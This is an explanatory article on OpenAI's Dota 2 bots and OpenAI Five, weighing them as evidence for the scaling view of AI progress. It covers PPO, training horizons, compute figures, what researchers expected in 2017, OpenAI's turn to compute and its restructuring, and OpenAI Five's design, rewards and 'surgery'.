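# OpenAI's Dota 2 and robot-hand results as evidence for the scaling view of AI progress

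## What the scaling view claims and what researchers expected in 2017

Between 2017 and 2019, OpenAI, an AI research company, trained software agents to play the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand to turn a block and later a Rubik's Cube. In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. A game takes about 45 minutes, and the best human teams play professionally. OpenAI used the same learning algorithm in both projects, which it had published in 2017. The projects were unusual for the amount of compute they used, meaning the calculation that goes into training a system.

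Many researchers took the results as support for the scaling view, which holds that AI progress comes mainly from applying known, general methods with more compute, more data and larger models. Discussions of it often run three claims together:

- (a) Existing algorithms go further with more compute than researchers thought.
- (b) Scale, more than new ideas, has driven AI progress.
- (c) Scaling known methods is enough to reach general AI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

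These claims need different evidence. One surprising success can establish (a), at least for the task in question. OpenAI (2018) stated (a) most plainly when it announced OpenAI Five, its system for playing Dota 2 as a team: "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit". The same sentence added the condition that the algorithms needed sufficient scale and a reasonable way of exploring the game.

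Claim (b) is about history, and settling it requires comparing how much extra compute and better algorithms each contributed across the whole field. A person can accept (a) and reject (b), because somebody had to invent the algorithm that scales. OpenAI's algorithm was about a month old when its first Dota 2 bot appeared in August 2017. Claim (c) is a forecast. Even if scale accounts for most progress so far, the next step could still need an idea nobody has had. In June 2018, Alex Irpan, who worked on reinforcement learning and robotics at Google, wrote of a "hardware hypothesis" that AI progress lacks only faster computers, which is close to (c). In the same post he guessed at a percentage split between hardware and software, which is one way of expressing (b).

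Claim (a) includes the words "than researchers thought", so its truth depends on what researchers thought in 2017. Readers need to know roughly how the agents learn to follow the researchers' reasons.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely and the others less likely. Nobody shows it the right move. For example, an agent might start on the first square of a five-square corridor with a coin on the last square. It can step left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action, and at the start it chooses left or right with equal probability. A small table of probabilities is enough to represent the policy for this corridor, but OpenAI used a neural network for Dota 2.

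Later rewards count for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.9, a coin four steps away counts for 0.66 and a coin forty steps away for about 0.015, so in a long corridor the coin hardly affects the first move. Deciding which of many earlier actions deserves credit for a late reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the corridor gets longer.

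Agents of this kind also learn to estimate the value of a position, meaning the discounted reward still to come from it. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the estimate predicted, and this difference is called the advantage. Training works on short fragments of play, so the estimated value at the end of a fragment stands in for all the reward after it. This way, earlier actions can get credit for later rewards. Once the agent has learned that the fourth square has a high value, stepping onto it from the third gets credit, even though that step brought no coin.

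The algorithm that OpenAI scaled up is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced in July of that year. It deals with a practical nuisance. Experience is expensive, so it is tempting to run several rounds of updates on the same batch. But the batch came from the old policy, and repeated updates on it often wreck the new one. PPO maximizes this quantity instead:

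L(θ) = E[ min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, E for the average over the batch and A for the advantage of an action. The ratio r is the probability that the new policy gives to the action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. "Clip" replaces r with the nearest end of the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε whenever r falls outside it, and a typical ε is 0.2. If the old policy stepped right with probability 0.5 and the step went well, training raises that probability, but at 0.6 the ratio reaches 1.2 and raising it further doesn't improve the objective. If the step went badly, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.4. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a probability that has moved in the wrong direction is still corrected at full strength. Clipping therefore prevents one lucky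 or unlucky batch from changing the policy drastically.

Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without it, which is worse than a random policy, though a single task (a two-legged runner) brought that average below zero.

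Unlike the corridor, Dota 2 requires an opponent and memory. In self-play, the agent trains against current and past copies of itself, so its opponent is always at about the right level. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explained that a system trained on a fixed dataset can only be as good as that dataset, while in self-play the data improve as the agent does. The agent needs memory because a Dota 2 team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and must keep track of enemies that have moved out of sight. OpenAI therefore built its policy around an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries a memory from one time step to the next.

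### Horizons, compute and ratings

How far ahead does such an agent look? Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the full account of OpenAI Five, define the horizon as

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time that one step takes. The fraction 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of all the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² and so on, so H is the total stretch of future that counts. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second, which makes T = 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993 the horizon is 0.133/0.0007, or 190 seconds, a little over three minutes. (Berner and colleagues say 180 seconds; the published γ is a rounded figure.) A reward one full horizon away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and at three horizons it is down to about 5%.

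OpenAI's 2018 announcement expressed horizons as half-lives. A half-life is the delay at which a reward counts half as much, and it equals about 0.69 of the horizon. The announcement put the longest half-life in the PPO paper at half a second and that of Rainbow, a strong Atari-playing agent from 2017, at 4.4 seconds. A three-minute horizon means a half-life of about two minutes, some 250 times the PPO paper's. Berner and colleagues treat the horizon as a proxy for long-term credit assignment, but it is a training setting, and an agent may not learn to plan that far ahead. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that the error signal in training ran back through only 16 time steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, so credit over longer periods had to pass through the value estimate.

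A petaflop/s-day, the unit for compute, is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. OpenAI Five had used about 770 of these, or roughly 6.7 × 10^22 operations, when it beat the world champions in April 2019. That number covers only the processors that updated the network, which Berner and colleagues estimate accounted for about 30% of the cost in dollars. Choosing actions during the practice games took another 30%, running the game itself a further 30%, and overheads the rest. The compute figure also leaves out failed experiments. It is useful for comparison with projects that count the same way, but it covers much less than the project's total cost.

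OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from game results, like Elo in chess. On the OpenAI Five scale, random play rates 0, and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80% of games. A hand-written bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs rated about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions rated 254. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of opponents. OpenAI's best one-on-one bot rated 90 on a separate scale, so its lower rating does not mean it was worse than the hand-written bot.

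### What researchers expected

OpenAI's announcement said that RL researchers, including its own, had "generally believed" that long time horizons would require fundamentally new advances. Writing from 2017 supports this account, even though OpenAI had a reason to play up how surprising its result was.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (March 2017) called long-term credit assignment "a major challenge" for deep RL (RL with neural networks), especially when rewards are rare. It proposed the remedy most people had in mind, hierarchical RL, which splits the agent into levels. A Manager sets a goal every so often, and a Worker chooses each move and earns an internal reward for pursuing the goal. A 45-minute game of Dota 2 has about 20,000 steps. A Manager that set a goal every hundred steps would make only 200 decisions, so credit for a win would have far fewer steps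 to pass back through. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later separated this effect from hierarchy's other possible benefits and found that it helped on a range of test tasks.

The best experimental evidence for pessimism came from DeepMind, the London AI company. In August 2017, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released a research version of *StarCraft II*, another long strategy game with partly hidden information, and tried standard deep RL on it. They tested three network designs, with 100 runs of each, against the easiest built-in opponent. The agents did not learn to win a single match. The most successful one lifted its buildings and floated them out of reach until the game ended in a tie at the 30-minute limit. Agents trained on the game's running score mostly left their starting workers to mine and built nothing.

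Vinyals and colleagues presented StarCraft II as too hard for current methods, and their results were consistent with that. The results do not show whether a new idea or more compute was needed. Each run lasted 600 million steps, which is between six and seven years of play at about three actions a second, whereas OpenAI's Dota 2 system of June 2018 played 180 years' worth of games every day.

Few people drew that distinction at the time. Days after the StarCraft paper, OpenAI showed a bot that beat professionals at a one-on-one version of Dota 2. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot And I Have Opinions*, Irpan (2017) was impressed but still thought current approaches could solve neither StarCraft nor the full game of Dota 2. "We need new ideas", he wrote. He expected RL to cope with controlling one character but to struggle with strategy. This expectation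 also shaped what people built. As late as September 2018, *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) used several levels of abstraction to make the full game manageable.

The other common complaint was that deep RL used data inefficiently and often failed for no visible reason. In February 2018, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) collected examples. Rainbow needed 18 million frames, about 83 hours of play, to match typical human scores on an Atari game that most people pick up in minutes, and that was a quarter of what the previous best method needed. Irpan also ran the same code ten times on a simple task, balancing a simulated pendulum, changing only the random seed. Three runs failed, and he remarked, "A 30% failure rate counts as working". He also cited agents that had learned laser tag in pairs and did badly when matched with an agent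 from a different training run, which suggested that a system trained against itself might struggle against unfamiliar opponents.

More compute helps with some of these complaints more than others. Irpan acknowledged, using games as his example, that wasted data matters less when a simulator can easily generate more and there are enough machines to run it. Instability is harder to overcome this way, because each repeat of a large run takes as much compute as the first. Irpan doubted that hardware would fix everything. Two years later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, Tessler replied that researchers had dealt with most of Irpan's problems, and credited "huge algorithmic advances". If that is right, it counts against (b), at least within RL. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists long-horizon decisions as a weakness of PPO and related algorithms.

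A few people were more hopeful about existing methods in 2017, and some of them worked on the Dota 2 project. In Y Combinator's November 2017 podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, the OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor complained that the field did very little work on the limits of its existing methods. He said that scaling up algorithms the team had already implemented was usually the fastest way to improve its results. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, expected larger models to show "qualitatively different behaviors". Both spoke three months after their one-on-one bot had beaten professionals, so they had the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI has said that the team started the project expecting to need something new.

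## The one-on-one Dota 2 bot of 2017 and OpenAI's turn to compute

OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot played only a small part of the game. In a one-on-one match, each player controls a single character, called a hero, and the two meet in one lane of the map. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lane in waves from both ends. A player who lands the killing blow on a creep, a "last hit", earns gold to spend on items. A player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying the opponent's tower. Some tournaments include this format, and OpenAI said it had not simplified the rules for the bot, but it did narrow the match-up. Irpan guessed at the time that both sides always played the same hero, Shadow Fiend, and OpenAI mentioned the raze, a Shadow Fiend attack, in its write-up. With one hero, one lane and no teammates, the bot did not need most of the strategy that Irpan expected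 RL to struggle with.

OpenAI gave the bot a list of numbers describing the heroes, the creeps and the nearby terrain, instead of the image on the screen. OpenAI got these numbers through a programming interface for bots that Valve, the game's maker, had released in December 2016, and tried to include only what a human player can see. The bot acted about as often as a human does. OpenAI rewarded it for winning, and also for basic measures such as health and last hits. Researchers call such extra rewards reward shaping, and it is one of the main ways to put human knowledge of a task into an RL system.

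People supplied other knowledge too. OpenAI gave the bot a few dozen sets of items it was allowed to buy. It also separately trained the opening manoeuvre, in which a good player walks in front of his own creeps to slow them down before the opponents meet. Brockman told Y Combinator that he first trained a network to imitate this from recordings of expert games, and that a colleague then improved it with RL. OpenAI's announcement, which Irpan quoted, had said the bot learned from scratch by self-play and did not use imitation learning. The network Brockman described is probably the one that played the professionals, in which case the announcement was wrong about the first moments of each game.

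### From March to August

Rafal Jozefowicz, one of about ten people on the project, spent about three months writing a bot by hand, until he thought he couldn't improve it much more. Jakub Pachocki then trained a bot with reinforcement learning that beat it after a week or two of work. This result favors learning over hand-written rules, but it doesn't show the effect of scale.

The table lists the milestones OpenAI published. The ratings come from the game's own matchmaking system. According to OpenAI, 15% of players were rated below 1,500, 58% below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500.

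| Date in 2017 | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Hand-coded opponent | First RL result: a hero learns to attack from a distance while backing away |
| Early June | Tester rated 1,500 | Bot wins |
| June 30 | Tester rated 3,000 | Bot wins most games |
| July 8 | Semi-professional rated 7,500 | Bot barely gets its first win |
| August 7 | Blitz, former professional, 6,200 | Bot wins 3–0 |
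| August 7 | Pajkatt, professional, 8,500 | Bot wins 2–1 |
| August 7 | CC&C, professional, 8,900 | Bot wins 3–0 |
| August 9 | Arteezy, a top player, 10,000 | Bot wins 10–0 |
| August 10 | Sumail, top one-on-one player, 8,300 | Bot wins 6–0 |
| August 11 | Dendi, former world champion, 7,300 | Bot wins 2–0 |

On May 8, the tester rated 1,500 reported that he was improving faster than the bot. Two months later, the bot won a game against someone better than 99.99% of players. The professional matches took place in Seattle during The International, the game's annual championship. The match against Dendi was a special event, and the team played most of the others in a converted locker room under the arena. Brockman said that before that week he had given the bot about an even chance.

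### How people beat the bot

Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand early, which none of the permitted item sets included. The wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view, and its owner can spend the charges to heal. The bot was usually very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand and it misjudged this fight.

Two days later the team found another fault: the newest version of the bot lost health in the first wave of creeps for no visible reason. The semi-professional tester tried to punish this and lost five times in a row before he worked out how to exploit it. The bot had learned to look weak, draw its opponent in and then attack. This worked against the copies of itself it trained with, but worked poorly against a very good player who didn't take the bait. With three hours left before Arteezy arrived, the team combined Monday's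 version, which played the first wave, with the new one, which took over afterwards.

More training alone got rid of the baiting, because the copies learned to counter it, but it could not have fixed the wand problem, because neither copy was allowed to buy the wand early. Somebody had to add the early wand to the list before the bot could learn about it through self-play. This meant altering a partly trained network to fit the new set-up without losing its skill. The team called this "surgery" and did it overnight because there was no time to train a new bot from scratch.

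OpenAI also set up about 50 computers at the event and invited players to beat the bot by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

- Attack the enemy creeps as they appear, so that they chase you around the map. Dozens of them end up following you, and meanwhile the bot's tower slowly falls.
- Buy two cheap items that make you faster than the bot at the start of the game, get an early kill, and then use the lead to get the second one.
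- Hit the bot with three to five razes in quick succession at the very start, which only strong players could do.

The first two are tricks that the bot had never faced when playing copies of itself. The third is closer to ordinary skill. Sumail had called the bot unbeatable in August, but by November, according to Brockman and Sidor, a professional who had played it hundreds of times was winning 20% or 30% of his games. Sidor said he had become about as good as the bot and wasn't using an exploit. OpenAI's description of its system as superhuman was fair for opponents who met it for the first time, but people could narrow the gap a good deal with practice.

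OpenAI thought it could fix each of these weaknesses in the one-on-one game. It did not expect that approach to work in the five-player game, where good players are often in unexpected places at unexpected times.

### What made the bot better

In May 2026, Brockman testified in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, accused the company and its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. According to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026), he said the first Dota bot Pachocki trained ran on 16 CPU cores, about what a powerful desktop computer had. After that, "every week they had 2x the CPU cores, and the AI got 2x better". He said the team kept expecting the gains to peter out, but that they never did.

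The number of cores can't have doubled every week throughout the project. OpenAI's first RL results date from March 1, and fourteen weekly doublings from 16 cores would have brought the team to about 262,000 cores by early June. According to an internal email of June 12, each Dota experiment used "1000+ cores". Going from 16 to 1,024 cores takes six doublings, so Brockman may be remembering a real burst of growth that lasted about six weeks.

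The meaning of "2x better" is also unclear. He may have been thinking of a chart in OpenAI's August 2017 post, which showed the bot's TrueSkill rating rising in nearly a straight line. Each extra point on such a scale multiplies the odds of winning by roughly the same factor, so OpenAI described the improvement as exponential. But the chart plotted skill against date, not compute, and the team was changing many things at once. OpenAI wrote at the time that the gains came from every part of the system, including new features (such as extra inputs to the network), better algorithms and more scale. That November, Brockman told Y Combinator that some points on the chart came from training the same experiment for longer, and many came from a new idea, a tweak or the removal of an unneeded part.

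The 2017 statements deserve more weight as evidence of what the team did because they were made at the time. Brockman testified nine years later, with a stake of about $30 billion in the company he was defending, as reported in Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026). People can misremember details within months. OpenAI's August post gives the score against Sumail as 6–0, but by November Brockman thought it was 5–0.

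Still, the later story differs from the earlier one mostly in emphasis. The June email also says that adding more distributed compute was improving the bot's performance. When Altman asked in November how much of the project was machine learning science, Sidor estimated perhaps a few person-weeks, with nearly all the rest going to engineering. He added that the science consisted largely of good bets about what not to do. This evidence fits the modest claim that existing algorithms can achieve more with additional compute than researchers had thought. It doesn't show how much of the bot's improvement came from compute, because nobody held the other factors fixed.

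One experiment gives a rough idea of how much human-designed rewards helped the bot. In August 2017 Irpan had thought it barely possible that OpenAI rewarded the bot only for winning or losing, and said this would make the result even cooler. OpenAI had used shaped rewards, but it also trained a bot with only the win-or-lose reward, and reported the result when it announced OpenAI Five in 2018. This bot trained about ten times more slowly, on 4,500 CPU cores and 16 GPUs (the graphics processors that train neural networks). It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, against 90 for the best bot with shaped rewards. If ratings on this scale convert to win rates as they do for OpenAI Five, the better bot would win well over 95% of the games between them.

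A rating of 70 is impressive for a system that receives no reward until the game is over, and it suggests that the algorithm could cope with very rare rewards. But adding a few rewards chosen by people helped about as much as a tenfold increase in compute, and the bot trained without them was still 20 points behind after its slower training. A longer run might have closed the gap.

### The case for more hardware

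OpenAI's leaders began to draw conclusions about money before their bot had beaten a professional. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a collection of private emails and messages that OpenAI published in response to Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI selected the messages and redacted parts of them, but they were written years before the lawsuit and show what people were telling each other at the time.

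Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who led much of its research, changed his mind about the importance of computing power. In February 2016 he told Elon Musk that AI lacked key ideas, which come from top people. He wrote that massive clusters of computers were worth having, but that "they play a less important role". By June 12, 2017 he was telling Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly.

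He argued that a lab without a large cluster could no longer compete. Such a cluster used to let a lab run many experiments side by side, which was of limited use, so a university group could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors, and could run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. He gave OpenAI's own Dota project as an example. Each experiment already needed more than 1,000 cores, although the networks were extremely small and the game was only the one-on-one version. Winning even the one-on-one game would take more compute, and the five-player game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

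Musk answered the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint. Sherwood News reports that Brockman thanked him that month for approaching Microsoft's chief executive about 10,000 Nvidia GPUs for the Dota work.

On July 12 Sutskever argued more generally that breakthroughs have usually come from models that take seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were doing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model, so the available hardware limits what anyone can discover. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run for a year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially each year, though he thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

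Sutskever thought AI needed new ideas as well as better hardware. The missing ideas he listed included how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another, or adapt to situations unlike its training. He expected people to find them with enough compute. His argument differs from the view that known methods need only more scale, because it treats compute as a way to speed up the search for new methods. Besides Dota, he cited the earlier success of neural networks in general, a Google project that had used about 100 times the usual compute to design an image classifier, and a Facebook paper on training with 256 GPUs at once.

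The email is good evidence of what Sutskever believed, or at least of what he wanted a funder to believe. Its forecasts were uneven. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and thought OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) by the end of August, but neither happened.

### From the bot to OpenAI LP

Talk of a new legal structure began that summer. On July 13 Brockman reported on a meeting about merging with a hardware startup. Musk had said at the meeting that a nonprofit was right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Brockman proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit for AI research and hardware from 2018. The win over Dendi in August added urgency to a discussion that was already under way. Musk wrote that night that it was "time to make the next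 step for OpenAI" and called the win "the triggering event".

The founders then failed to agree on terms. Brockman testified that in August Altman proposed an equal split between the four of them, and that Musk rejected it (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). In September OpenAI turned down Musk's terms, which by its account would have given him a majority stake, initial control and the post of chief executive. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. In court he presented himself as defending OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman said Musk had wanted to control the company and profit from it (Axios, 2026, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*).

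In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company under the nonprofit's control that could take money from investors but capped their returns. In 2024 OpenAI said that it had needed billions of dollars for compute and had to change its structure to raise the money. It traced this need to the Dota project, where it "would need far more compute" than it had first imagined.

This account may be tidied up. OpenAI dates the realization to early 2017, but the emails it prints in support are from June and July. Musk had already suggested a standard corporation alongside a nonprofit in November 2015, before OpenAI was announced. The founders also had private motives. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. In court, Musk's lawyer read out a passage from Brockman's journal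 in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Lopatto, who was reporting from the courtroom, thought the journal made Brockman look unreliable.

Musk and OpenAI disagreed about nearly everything else at trial, but they agreed that OpenAI had needed more money. Musk's lawyer told the jury that this had become clear by 2017, and that the founders eventually settled on a for-profit arm with capped returns to support the nonprofit, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The sums also make the need plausible. Musk put his own donations at $38 million, a small fraction of the hardware budget Sutskever had in mind. Brockman put OpenAI's computing costs at roughly $30 million in 2017 and an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The later figure also covers serving OpenAI's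 many users.

The judge said the trial came down to whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). It did not have to decide whether a Dota bot had doubled in strength every week, so its verdict doesn't support that part of Brockman's testimony.

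### Pachocki's recollection

Pachocki, who trained the first RL bot and is now OpenAI's chief scientist, traces the company's turn to compute to more than Dota. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay mainly about the dangers of fast AI progress, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI "deeply internalized" around 2017 that growing compute drives progress. He says the company had seen consistent returns to scaling in projects on self-play, robotics and language modelling, and then went looking for much more compute than it had planned. He also makes a strong form of the claim that scale has driven progress more than ideas have. In his view, new algorithms are largely discoveries that people make along the path of scaling, and meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute.

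He was looking back after nine years as a leader of a company that had bet on scale and done very well from it, though he was not testifying in court. The 2017 record best supports his account on self-play, but it points the other way on robotics. In the June email, Sutskever credited the robotics team's progress to a new algorithm, hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating whatever they achieved as the goal. He called it "non-obvious, simple, and effective" and did not mention scale. OpenAI's main robot-hand results came in 2018 and 2019, so "around 2017" covers them only loosely.

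Language is a mixed case. In November 2017 Brockman described a network that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The network also learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, better than earlier systems built for that task, but a slightly smaller network did not show the effect. According to a digest by biechi, in *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said in a February 2018 lecture that simply training bigger, deeper language models would bring surprising results. The lecture came before OpenAI's first GPT model, so Pachocki was not attributing a later idea to the period.

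Language was not yet the main plan, however. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk about the next three years and described self-play among competing agents as the credible path on the software side, saying that Dota and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had validated it. Sutskever had likewise expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI by experimenting in a competitive simulation with many agents. Pachocki calls language the most notable of the three projects only "in retrospect". In 2017 the lab wanted more computers mainly to do more of what had worked in Dota.

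## OpenAI Five: how it was built, trained and tested

In the five-on-five game, an agent must cooperate with four others across the whole map, against opponents who are often out of sight. Berner and colleagues compared the problem with chess and Go, where computers had already beaten the best human players.

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2, as OpenAI Five played it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves or steps in a game | 80 | 150 | About 20,000 |
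| Numbers describing a position | About 1,000 | About 6,000 | About 16,000 |
| Available actions | 35 | 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| Hidden information | No | No | Yes |

The number of actions is so large because each action has several parts. At every step, OpenAI Five chose a main action for each hero, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. It also chose one of up to 189 units as a target, one of 81 points on a small grid in case the action needed a location, and a delay of zero to three frames. With the maximum of 30 main actions, this gives 30 × 189 × 81 × 4 = 1,837,080 combinations. Most are useless at any given moment, because a spell is still recharging or has no valid target. Berner and colleagues counted the usable actions in two games against professionals and found averages of 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero.

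Valve also updated Dota 2 frequently, so an agent that was going to face professionals had to be able to play the current version.

### From observations to actions

Like the one-on-one bot, OpenAI Five got its observations from the game's programming interface instead of the screen. The 16,000 numbers covered the position, health and speed of every visible unit, the heroes' items and spells, and a coarse map. When an enemy hero walked out of sight, the network kept receiving that hero's last visible state and the time since then. The network relied on its LSTM to retain any other useful information from earlier in the game.

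Several layers of the network condensed the numbers into a single vector, which went into the LSTM. The LSTM's output gave the probabilities of the possible actions and the estimated value of the position. The final version had about 159 million parameters (adjustable numbers), 84% of them in the LSTM.

Five copies of this network played together, one for each hero. They had identical parameters but separate memories, and an extra input indicated which hero each copy controlled. In June 2018 OpenAI pointed out that the copies had no explicit channel for communication. Irpan (2018) had expected teamwork to require one, at least a feed of what the other four had just done, but then noticed that the observations practically contained such a feed. If a teammate has lost mana, the energy that spells use, and one of its spells has started recharging, it has just cast that spell. The final network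 also pooled part of the processed observations across the five copies, though their inputs were already nearly identical.

### Rewards, team spirit and self-play

OpenAI wanted its agents to win, but also rewarded them for much else. The researchers wrote the list of rewards at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of Dota 2, and made only minor changes later. Every hero on a team received 5 for a win, 6 for destroying an enemy barracks and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower. A hero that gained 100 gold got 0.6, and one that died lost 1. Killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill were already so highly rewarded.

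The system then subtracted the other team's average from these rewards, so that the two sides couldn't both gain by leaving each other alone. It also shrank every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, because heroes become so powerful that the late game would otherwise dominate training. It did this by multiplying the rewards by 0.6^(t/10), where t is the number of minutes played. After 45 minutes this factor was about 0.1, so a barracks was worth 0.6 while a win was still worth 5.

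A setting called team spirit, written τ, decided how far heroes shared their rewards:

r = (1 − τ)·ρ + τ·ρ̄

Here ρ is what the hero earned itself, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, and r is what the hero received in training. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the others nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. Low team spirit gives a hero clearer feedback on its own actions, which helps while it is learning to fight, but OpenAI's ultimate goal was the team's success.

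Berner and colleagues also trained a small version that was rewarded only at the end of the game. It reached a rating of 155, enough to beat the hand-written bot consistently, but it needed far more practice than a version with the usual rewards. They watched its games and judged that it played the opening less well and had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its practice games against its current self and 20% against older versions, because an agent that only plays its latest copy can forget how to beat strategies that the copy no longer uses. Each older version had a score that determined how often it was picked. The score fell whenever the current agent beat that version, so old opponents that could still win came up more often.

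### How Rapid produced and used experience

Rapid, OpenAI's system for running PPO across many machines, worked in a loop:

1. Rollout machines ran the practice games on ordinary processors. They ran them at about half speed, because each machine could then handle slightly more than twice as many games.
2. A separate pool of GPUs ran the network and chose the actions, about 60 observations at a time.
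3. After every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, a rollout machine sent its record to another pool of GPUs, the optimizers. Each optimizer stored what it received, drew random samples from the store and calculated how to change the network. The optimizers then averaged their results, so that they all made the same change.
4. After 32 such updates, the optimizers published the new parameters. The GPUs that chose the actions picked them up within a minute or so, often in the middle of a game.

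In an early version, the rollout machines sent data to the optimizers only after a game ended. A game could take up to two hours, and by then the optimizers had made thousands of updates. Updates based on such old data were often useless or harmful.

The batch size follows from the number of optimizers. Each one drew 120 samples at a time, and each sample was a run of 16 consecutive steps. The system had up to 1,536 optimizers, so at its peak one update averaged over

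1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120 steps

This is about four and a half days of Dota 2, with five heroes acting at every step. (Berner and colleagues' list of settings has a slightly higher peak of 3,145,728, from 128 samples per optimizer.) Just running the games to produce this much experience took 80,000 to 172,800 processor cores.

### What people built in

Besides the rewards, OpenAI's staff supplied a good deal of the finished player:

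- Scripts bought the items and chose the order in which heroes improved their spells. Berner and colleagues thank a player known as Tortedelini for guides and builds.
- Scripts also decided which items a hero kept ready for use, and controlled the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.
- In training, the team randomized the heroes' starting strength, the line-ups and the items. It took the substitute items from records of what people usually buy, the one place where the project used data from human games.
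- OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. It also did without four items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once.
- A search program picked the heroes before each match. It used the network's own estimate of the chance of winning, calculated for all 4,900,896 ways to draw two teams from 17 heroes, and chose the hero that left the opponents with the least damaging reply.

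Irpan (2019) pointed out that this search would not have worked for the whole game. With 117 heroes there are more than 20 quadrillion pairs of teams, so OpenAI would have needed a system that learned to draft.

The randomizations addressed particular problems. OpenAI's first agent, in March 2017, beat other bots but got confused against people, and began to beat them once the team varied the units' properties in training. Roshan is a powerful monster that drops a valuable item when it dies. Heroes that met Roshan early in training always lost and learned to stay away, so the team set its health at random between zero and full, which made some of the fights easy. At one stage all five heroes preferred to stay together in one lane, so the team assigned heroes to lanes and penalized them for leaving, but a later experiment showed that this had helped little.

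OpenAI described the system as learning entirely from self-play. This is accurate for the neural network, which started from random parameters and never imitated a human game, but less accurate for the system as a whole, because the network never had to learn which items to buy.

### Surgery

OpenAI Five was trained in a single run from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019. During the run, Valve changed the game, and the team kept adding heroes' abilities, items and observations. Starting again after each change would have cost too much, so the team routinely used a method it had improvised overnight in 2017, called surgery, which adapted the existing model so that training could continue. It performed more than twenty successful surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many others failed.

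The aim was a new network that played exactly like the old one at first, in spite of its different shape. Suppose the team wants to add an input, such as the time until the next neutral creeps appear. The old network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, W. The new table is

Ŵ = [ W 0 ]

so the new input gets a weight of zero. Whatever its value, it adds nothing, and the network chooses the same actions as before. Training can then move the weight away from zero if the input turns out to be useful.

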